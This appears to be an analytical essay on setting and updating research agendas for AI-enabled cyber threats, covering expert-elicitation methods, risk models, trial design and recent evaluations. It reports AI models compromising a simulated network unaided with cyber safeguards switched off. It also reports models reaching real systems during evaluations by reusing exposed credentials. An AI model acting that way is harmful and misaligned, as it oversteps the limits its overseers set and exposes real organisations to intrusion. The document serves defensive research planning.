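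A longer list is more informative. If two panels ranked all 68 candidates and their rankings were unrelated, the rank correlation would exceed 0.24 only about one time in 40. But two panels can get a high correlation by agreeing on which ideas are weak while disagreeing about the best ones, so the organisers should also count how many candidates appear in both top tens. Unrelated rankings would share one or two by chance.

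The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) cites research on American health grants and concludes that, beyond a summary verdict, two reviewers agree on a proposal little more often than chance would predict. Averaging a panel's judgments removes some of this noise, but it can't remove a misunderstanding that the panelists have all talked each other into.

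Experts can misread the question they are asked, as happened in a small study by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware successfully with the help of an AI model. They told the experts which task was the hardest the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and that the group's chance without AI was 25 per cent. Seven of the 20 people invited finished, and the researchers excluded two of the seven for misreading the question.

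The organisers had split the experts into two groups, because people in larger groups tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. Both groups received the same material, and each included people from the public and private sectors. These are the remaining five experts' estimates for an exercise that took the fastest human team about four hours:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
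| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that tidy exercises reveal little about messy, real malware development. Five people are too few to prove anything about experts in general, but an organiser who had run only one of the groups would have reported a near-consensus that depended on who was in it.

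### Delphi and IDEA

Structured elicitation is meant to keep the benefits of discussion without this kind of herding. In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire privately. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity protects a junior researcher who disagrees with a famous one. However, people may move towards the middle because they dislike being outliers, and the final agreement looks the same whether they were persuaded or gave in.

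*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, covered 24 areas of AI risk. It reports that in 18 of them, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10 per cent or more if current trends continue. More than a million deaths, for example, would count as catastrophic. The forecasts are about threats rather than defences, and nobody can score most of them for years.

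The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a variant of Delphi. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They share evidence and check whether they understood the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages these.

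SaferAI's pilot used this procedure. On the easiest exercise, one expert's estimate fell from 75 to 30 per cent after the discussion, which suggests that talking clarified something. The discussion also raised questions the organisers hadn't answered, such as how well defended the target was and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or just once. The 2026 panel must have had similar doubts when scoring "permission frameworks for AI agents" from 1 to 5, but it apparently had no second round in which to act on them.

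A meeting can also be held after all the survey answers are in. In October 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and the Future of Life Institute began a project to record what national security professionals think about advanced AI (IST, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, 111 people answered the survey between late April and mid-July 2026. IST then brought together people from industry, government and research to examine the results (Verman and Karlen, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey*, October 2026).

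Running the survey before the meeting has an advantage over the usual workshop, because a persuasive participant can't change the numbers. The survey found, for example, that the US government can't verify what leading AI companies claim about their systems. Participants can then discuss what "verify" would involve and whether the finding points to a shortage of staff, legal powers or access. However, they may be explaining answers that other people gave. An organiser could reduce the guesswork by collecting written reasons with the survey. The organiser could also ask participants to predict the results before seeing them, since findings that surprise nobody probably need less discussion.

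### Should better forecasters count for more?

IDEA gives every expert the same weight. The American mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser knows the answers to these questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer.

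The organiser then calculates two scores for each expert. Statistical accuracy measures whether the truth falls inside the expert's ranges about as often as it should. An expert whose 90 per cent ranges contain only four answers out of ten is badly overconfident. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, since a very wide range can contain the truth without being useful. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

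Here is an invented example, in which three experts estimate how much a new tool would reduce successful break-ins:

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Weight | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 75% | 10% |
| B | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 25% | 30% |
| C | 0.001 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0 (below cut-off) | 80% |

Weighting the experts equally gives an average reduction of 40 per cent. The weighted average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15 per cent. (The full model combines the experts' whole probability distributions, whose averages combine in the same way.) The project looks excellent under equal weighting but fairly ordinary under the weighted average, because the most enthusiastic expert was also the most overconfident.

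Whether weighting beats equal averages is disputed. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke himself examined 33 professional studies. Weighting did better in 32 of them when they tested it on the same questions they had used to set the weights, which is not a fair test. They then set the weights with 80 per cent of the questions and tested the results on the rest. Weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies on an index combining accuracy and information. Its statistical accuracy was worse than that of equal averages, but it scored higher overall because it gave much narrower ranges. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, had earlier found an advantage for weighting in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke's side replied that Clemen's method, which left out one question at a time, was biased against weighting.

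I expect the gain to be smaller still for AI security, because good test questions are scarce. An expert may remember last year's number of reported software flaws and still be a poor judge of a chip nobody has built. Forecasts that can be checked within a few months would be closer to the task. An organiser could ask how many flaws the US government will add next month to its list of those under active attack, or how many exercises a model due for testing will solve. Even if the organiser never used the answers to weight the experts' judgements, they would show whether the panel was systematically too confident or too slow to expect change.

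A panel's ranking depends partly on when it expects a threat to arrive, and that forecast may need revising within months. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts and successful forecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write "elite exploits", attack code that can take control of widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. The last responses came in January 2026, a few months before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared. Halstead and Righetti now call both dates conservative. A panel that expects a threat in five years can reasonably favour slow, thorough defences, but it would rank the candidates differently if it expected the threat in one year.

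### What a risk model adds

A quantitative risk model breaks a threat into parts that people can estimate separately. In SaferAI's larger study, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used four:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten small companies a year, 2 per cent of attacks succeed and each success costs £500,000. The expected harm is £10 million a year. If faster patching reduces the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the expected harm falls to £7.5 million. A supporter of faster patching then has to defend a specific number, which a critic can dispute without rejecting the whole idea.

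The study covered nine types of attack, but human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts and nine accepted. Each had to give about 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons, which took weeks or months. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it.

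The researchers also tested whether each expert gave wider ranges when far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly allowed for the chance that their colleagues knew better. This test measures fit with the group rather than accuracy. Unlike Cooke's model, the study didn't test the experts on questions with known answers, and the researchers acknowledge that the whole group could have been far from the truth.

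For the other eight types of attack, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts, and one human expert checked the results. In the ransomware case, which has both human and model estimates, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's. Simulated experts cost much less, but this evidence suggests they can't replace a second human panel.

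The results indicate that the AI available in October 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine cases. The apparent decreases in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, arose partly because the language model's ranges were narrower than the baseline's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

A more basic objection is that the models are static. In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post about the project, a reader pointed out that attacks may multiply if they become very profitable, and that companies losing a lot of money will improve their defences. In the example above, the benefit of faster patching would disappear if criminals responded with a third more attacks. Krys, one of the SaferAI researchers, agreed that being static was probably the models' biggest drawback so far.

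The same reader asked whether a detailed model was any more accurate than asking experts for the total. Halstead and Righetti tried both and consider the results broadly consistent. Their model implied that widespread access to elite exploits would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to expected damage from the first major worm attack, and direct estimates suggested a three- to fivefold increase in risk. However, much of the input came from the same 17 to 21 people, who had all read a draft of the report.

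They also asked about two defences, which brings their survey closer to a check on priorities than most risk models are. The defences were keeping models on the developer's servers with safeguards, and giving trusted defenders unrestricted access four months before anyone could download the model. The median expert and the median forecaster thought each would reduce the risk, but people disagreed a lot about how much, and several doubted that four months was long enough.

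Others are adapting the same tools to regulation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, to help decide how much AI-enabled cyber risk is too much. Even a rough sketch of such a diagram would help a workshop. If nobody can say which probability in it a candidate is supposed to change, the panel probably isn't ready to score that candidate.

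### From "faster patching" to a trial

"Faster patching", which the 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends, can't fail as it stands. Some organisation somewhere will patch something faster. To test it, somebody has to specify four things:

- who is protected: small hospitals that run their own computer systems
- from which attack: ransomware that gets in through a known flaw in internet-facing software
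- by how much: the share of hospitals that close a critical flaw within seven days rises from 40 to 70 per cent
- by when: within 12 months of starting to use an automated patching service

The figures are invented, but a simple trial could show that a claim in this form is false. The researchers recruit hospitals and randomly choose half to get the service now and half to get it a year later. Seven days after the next critical flaw appears in software that all the hospitals use, an outside team scans them. Hospitals that switched the service off still count in the group that received it, because a tool has failed in practice if administrators get annoyed and disable it.

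Ideally the trial would count break-ins, but they are too rare. If 4 per cent of hospitals had such a break-in each year and the service halved that, the researchers would need about 1,140 hospitals in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need only about 40 in each group to detect a rise in prompt patching from 40 to 70 per cent.

Patching within seven days is a useful measure only if it prevents break-ins. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) reports that the time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation has shrunk from weeks to days or hours. If attackers now exploit a flaw by the second day, the trial could report a success that protects hardly anyone. The team should therefore also measure patching within 24 hours. It should count outages too, since a bad patch can take down a hospital's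 records, which is some of the same harm ransomware causes.

Before starting, the researchers should publish what would count as failure, such as an improvement of less than ten percentage points or a doubling of outages. Otherwise they will tend to describe a disappointing result as promising.

One successful trial supports only the candidate tested, so checking the ranking requires trials of several candidates, including some from the bottom half of the list. If low-ranked candidates do just as well as high-ranked ones, the panel's ranking was of little use. Testing only the top-ranked candidates would not reveal this. Some candidates, such as deterrence strategies, can't be tested this way because no one can randomly assign countries to them.

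### Simulated networks and pilots

Researchers can test a defence sooner by building a copy of a company's network and letting an AI agent attack it, with the defence switched on in some runs and off in others. They can repeat the attack as often as their budget allows without harming anyone.

When a test has few runs, a defence that does nothing can appear to work by chance. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. Suppose that it then failed in all ten attempts against a new defence. If the defence did nothing and the three successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, all three would land in the undefended attempts about one time in ten.

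The Institute's network also had no live defenders and no real-time response, so the Paris Peace Forum interprets the result as evidence about weakly defended systems, not hardened ones. A simulation used to test a defence can make an attack look too easy, because it may lack the security team that would have noticed the intruder. It can also make an attack look too hard, because it lacks the employee who approves every request for access, the forgotten server and the criminal who studies the defence for a month before trying again.

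A pilot in a few real organisations would bring most of these back. The defence can begin by only recording what it would have blocked, so researchers can count false alarms before it interrupts anyone's work. But organisations that volunteer for a pilot are likely to be better run than average. A criminal who finds one protected may also attack another instead, and researchers would count that as a success for the pilot.

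### Who can run the tests?

Many of these tests require a leading AI model, and most outside researchers can use one only on the developer's terms. The Paris Peace Forum's July 2026 paper, which is mainly about how funders distribute money for research on AI-enabled cyber risk, lists this as one of five practical obstacles. For the paper, the Forum and the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. Access has improved mainly for government institutes and approved evaluators. Everyone else needs permission from the companies whose products they want to assess, and those companies can withdraw it. Defensive programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing have widened access, as CyberScoop notes, but the developers still decide who gets it.

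Testers are also limited by how much computing power they can afford. A model appears more capable when testers use more of it, so the Paris Peace Forum warns that those with small budgets will underestimate what the model can do. In a test of a defence, a small budget means weaker attacks, which make the defence look better than it is. A university that reports that a defence stopped every attack should therefore also report how much the attacks cost.

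Funding is also slow. One American philanthropist told the consultation that getting from a call for proposals to payment takes at least five months. Early in 2026, the length of hacking task that leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. A team that plans its test around the best model available when the call opens may therefore not be paid until newer models can complete tasks twice as long. Funders could help by paying for a test that researchers can rerun on each new model, rather than for a single result.

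The paper is also meant to recruit funders and researchers to a coalition that the Forum runs. The coalition plans first to produce a list of research priorities that funders and researchers agree on. One researcher consulted for the paper doubted that the field's main problem was a lack of priorities: "We already broadly know what we need to study". This researcher thought the field lacked a shared way to run studies that others could reproduce and compare.

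Data on real attacks is even harder to get than models, because different companies see different parts of an attack. An AI developer sees what users ask its model to do, but rarely whether the attack worked. If anyone can download the model, its developer sees almost nothing. A network security company sees suspicious traffic, and the maker of the software on the victim's laptop sees the damage, but neither can usually tell whether AI was involved. No agreed standard exists for labelling an incident as AI-related, so even companies willing to pool their records might not be able to match them up.

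The hospital trial avoids this problem by counting every break-in or unpatched flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. A trial of a tool for detecting AI-written malware could not avoid it, because the researchers would first need to know which malware AI had written.

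## Has the medium term arrived, and how often must an agenda be redone?

Brundage and colleagues wrote the Oxford agenda for the medium term, which they defined as a period, starting in 2023 at the earliest, in which malicious AI is common, people routinely defend against it, and neither side can manage entirely without humans. That date has passed, but whether the rest of the definition fits the end of 2026 depends largely on how much attackers and defenders can now leave to AI. The best evidence about attackers comes from a British government test whose results appeared on 1 December.

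### An attack without human help

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had left a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks. Zero Energy had no such path and followed many good security practices, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Three OpenAI models then tried to take it over without human help:

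| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its networks before. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 75 per cent success rate would succeed in all 12 only about 3 per cent of the time.

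The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

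The safeguards may not matter for long, because attackers can eventually get similar abilities from models that anyone can download and modify. The Decoder reports that such models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on an older and easier AISI network. If the same lag applied to Zero Energy, a downloadable model could beat it by about the middle of 2027. The lack of defenders in the test matters more. In a typical run, a security team would have had 15 hours to notice GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough for a good team but not for a small firm where nobody checks alerts over the weekend. Only a repeat on a corrected network would show how much the setup error helped.

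Some attacks are still too hard for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

But real networks can be much easier to break into than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These accidents arguably show better than any simulation that AI can get into some real systems on its own.

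### Where are the attacks?

In September, Martin wrote that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. If a break-in costs $168, the number of break-ins should have risen a lot.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found something similar in the public records of software flaws. Mosk compared large US technology firms that had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing, with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change.

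Mosk also reports that the share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. Much of that fall reflects the rise in disclosures rather than a gain for defenders, since the share halves if disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same. The number exploited is more informative than the share. It did not change, so attackers apparently did not exploit the extra flaws but still exploited as many as before.

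The quiet may have followed because defenders fixed the most useful flaws first, because criminals see no need for new flaws while stolen passwords still work, or because some attacks went unnoticed. Restricted access to the strongest models probably also contributes, in which case the quiet may end when downloadable models catch up. The September observation came before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it is weak evidence of what attackers could do with a model of that kind.

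### Which parts of the definition hold?

| Part of the definition | End of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023 or later | Holds |
| Malicious AI is common | Holds for fraud and impersonation, less clear for break-ins |
| People routinely defend against it | Holds for large technology companies, patchy elsewhere |
| Attackers still need people | Fails for at least some poorly watched networks |
| Defenders still need people | Holds |

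In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers and reports and found that most kinds of AI-assisted attack on people already had significant real-world effects. In one case, criminals used a deepfake of a chief financial officer on a video call to steal $25 million. The review found no work on using AI to install patches, as opposed to writing them. An earlier version of the paper cites an average of 471 days for hospitals to install a patch, so even a record number of new patches can leave hospitals exposed for more than a year.

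The medium term is defined as the period when AI cannot yet remove the need for people in "either" attack or defence, which leaves unclear when it ends. It may already be ending if it lasts only until one side can do without people, but it probably has years left if it lasts until both can. The first reading is more useful to a funder, because defences aimed at human attackers start to lose value once attacks no longer need people, whether or not defence still does. On that reading, the medium term has arrived but could be short.

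### Why defenders still need people

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains the last row of the table in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success when an exploit works or the malware contacts its owner, and automated tools are good at pursuing such signals. A defender often has no such signal and acts on the live system that the company depends on. A bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage the defender was trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

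Chismon suggests starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising threat intelligence, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes is low-risk on all five criteria, whereas rewriting a hospital's firewall rules at night is high-risk on most of them.

The argument is convincing for live networks but weaker for software repair. A programmer can test an AI-written patch on a copy of the program to see whether it stops the attack and leaves other functions working. That may be why automated patching did well in DARPA's competition, while software that defends live networks against intruders is still mostly a research subject. The NCSC is already building Cyber Shield, a system of AI agents meant to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure.

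### What experts expect

The NCSC has published a series of assessments of how AI will affect cyber threats. The first came out in January 2024, and the next, in May 2025, looked ahead to 2027. The latest, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, followed in autumn 2026 and looks ahead to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency thinks attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports a related warning that Britain will likely face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by the same year.

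"Likely" matters here because NCSC assessments use a fixed scale in which each such word stands for a range of probabilities. The headline of the agency's own announcement, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, omits the word and describes the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". A workshop that set its time horizon from the headline would be treating a likely event as certain.

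In their 2026 rapid consultation, the National Academies expect attackers to gain from AI first and defenders possibly later, because AI can shorten attackers' work more easily. It can reduce the steps needed to find a flaw, write an exploit or deceive an employee, whereas defence involves checking alerts, coordinating teams and changing systems that people are using. In the longer run, defenders could benefit from knowing their own networks. With a shared, up-to-date picture of the whole system, which an outsider would find hard to copy, AI could continuously look for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders. This would take sustained investment and coordination, and the summary gives no date for it.

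A survey by Potter and colleagues puts numbers on much the same forecast. Experts rated the future balance from 0 (only attackers benefit from AI) to 100 (only defenders do), with 50 as parity:

| Years ahead | Average rating | Standard deviation | Reported advantage to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.2 | 25.3 | 31.7% |
| 5 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 12.8% |
| 10 | 49.8 | 26.0 | 0.46% |

The percentages are easy to misread. They are not probabilities, and they do not mean that attackers will win 31.7 per cent more often. They match the distance from parity divided by 50:

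(50 − 34.2) / 50 = 31.6%

which differs from the published figure only because the average is rounded. The average expert therefore placed the two-year balance about a third of the way from parity to the point where only attackers benefit.

The experts disagreed widely about the ten-year outlook, though their average answer was close to parity. Their answers had a standard deviation of 26, compared with about 29 for answers picked at random from the whole scale. Some must have expected defenders to be well ahead and others the opposite. The average's second decimal place is meaningless, because if 34 people answered, one of them raising their answer by eight points would have erased the attackers' lead.

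Only 34 of the 129 people who opened the survey finished it, though some questions had up to 46 answers. The researchers recruited respondents through colleagues, who passed the survey on to their contacts. The National Academies also cite the paper, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. Still, the two-year result is fairly reliable, since sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce an average so far below 50.

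The same experts expected AI to need a little over two years, on average, to carry out a range of attack activities by itself. Zero Energy suggests that this estimate was too long. Such predictions can be hard to check, even afterwards. In 2018, for example, Brundage and colleagues cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62 per cent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year, but they also pointed out that AI-driven attacks can be hard to tell from human work or simple automation.

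### What changes while the authors write

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a delay of m months, it therefore grows by a factor of

2^(m / 4.7)

The last column below applies that pace to the delays of three workshops, including the one in Oxford, although AI was not improving at that pace in 2017.

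| Workshop | Meeting | Publication | Delay | Growth at the 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | February 2017 | February 2018 | 12 months | 5.9 times |
| NIST, first Cyber AI Profile workshop | April 2025 | August 2026 | 16 months | 10.6 times |
| NIST, AI incident management | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 months | 2.4 times |

Deepfakes became widespread while the Oxford paper was being written. This could be added to the text, but the participants had already voted. After NIST's workshop on the Cyber AI Profile but before the full record appeared, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and NIST held another workshop on a later draft. The six-month delay was awkward too, because NIST's incident workshop met in May, and during the summer four companies' models got into real systems, the kind of incident the participants had met to discuss.

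The panel for the AI Security Priorities agenda, published in July 2026, scored candidates such as confidential computing and agent permissions before any model had beaten Zero Energy. Knowing that a model had done so might not have changed the ranking, but a panelist who gave a candidate a 3 because they believed unaided attacks were years away might now give it a 5, which adds 99 points on the project's scale.

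In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May newer models had surpassed that projection as well. An organiser who planned a year's work on the November figure would have allowed for growth of 2.8 times, while the February figure implies nearly six.

### What ages and what lasts

Tests of particular abilities become outdated fastest. By May, Mythos Preview had beaten both of AISI's earlier simulated networks. Zero Energy took five months to build and was beaten the first time AISI used it. A funder who had paid only for that network would now have a test that can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, though it could still measure weaker models or show whether a new defence stops a strong one. The lasting priority is the ability to keep producing harder tests, so an agenda should recommend funding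 a team every year rather than a single test.

The National Academies expect that restrictions on access will also help only temporarily, because the technology spreads. If downloadable models are about seven months behind, a scheme that gives defenders early access to a new model gives them a head start of roughly that long, or less if someone steals the model.

Work on secure software and incident sharing stays relevant much longer. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. It expects them to exploit mostly old weaknesses. A company that removes exposed passwords and retires unmaintained software is therefore safer against both amateur hackers and advanced models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Incident sharing does not depend on a forecast, since companies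 can report whatever happens.

A priority can last even as its details go out of date. "Secure software" would have been the right heading in both 2018 and 2026, but the projects under it would have been quite different. In 2018, finding flaws was hard enough to deserve research in its own right. By 2026, the shortage was of people to check and install patches.

### Four ways to keep an agenda current

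Organisers could revise an agenda every year. Scientists revised the Singapore Consensus 13 months after the first meeting, with more than 100 people involved. If each gave two days, that would come to over 200 working days, not counting the writing. Rescoring an existing list takes much less time. For the 2026 project, if each of the 14 panellists gave two hours and each of the seven effort raters gave one, rescoring would take 35 hours, plus the researchers' time to recount existing efforts. But rescoring covers only the ideas already on the list, so organisers would also need to invite new ones.

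A funder could **commission a rapid consultation**. The National Academies produced one with money from a family fund, and it included no formal recommendations, findings or policy advice. That presumably made it quicker to agree on, but a funder has to work out the priorities alone. Rapid work also has to rely heavily on existing papers, so it can repeat their mistakes. A rapid consultation is better suited to a sudden question, such as who benefits from a new kind of model, than to a choice between 68 projects.

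One option is to **set up a standing council**. In June 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), known for its lists of common security risks, announced an Agentic Research Council. Poireault (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that it will keep a public pipeline of research topics, hold regular working groups and sponsor PhDs. A pipeline need never be a year out of date, and outsiders can see what is on it. But maintaining it takes continual work: a working group of 15 people who meet for an hour every two weeks uses 390 hours a year, about 11 times as many as the rescoring above. The topics may also follow the interests of regular attendees. The council's first subject is the security of interacting agents, on which one of its founders had just co-written a paper. PhDs also take years, so they are a slow way to answer questions about this year's agents.

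An agenda can tie its priorities to trigger events, which applies the if-then idea that biosecurity experts supported in Paris to a research list. The organisers decide beforehand which event reopens which priorities, who has to act and by when. For example, if a model takes over AISI's hardest network unaided in at least half its runs, the panel has 30 days to rescore every candidate priority that assumes a human attacker. This takes almost no work in a year without trigger events, but someone has to watch for them and keep the panel available.

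Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, warned of rising risk from advanced AI over the coming months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, and NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* quickly followed. A panel that reopened its list each time would have met three times in eight months, and its members might soon have stopped taking part.

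Choosing a trigger event is also difficult. A trigger based on laboratory tests can go off long before criminals change their behaviour, as the gap between Zero Energy and the September figures suggests. One based on real attacks goes off only after people have been attacked, and it needs data that companies rarely share. Using one of each would at least show whether laboratory results and real attacks were changing together.

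Different parts of an agenda need review at different intervals. If a priority stays sensible until models can handle tasks four times as long, it needs review after two doublings of task length, which take 9.4 months at AISI's February estimate of the pace and 16 months at its November estimate. Tests, access rules and anything that assumes a human attacker should follow that schedule, with surprises triggering an earlier review. Secure software and incident sharing could go two years between reviews, as long as someone checks the projects under each heading more often.

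Revision also disrupts the people doing the work. A team designing a secure chip over four years cannot start again whenever the ranking changes, and good engineers will avoid a funder who might cancel their project each year. The funder could instead write the triggers into the grant, so that the team knows them before it starts. For example, if unaided attacks become common in the second year, the team might have to test its design against an AI attacker before receiving the third year's money.
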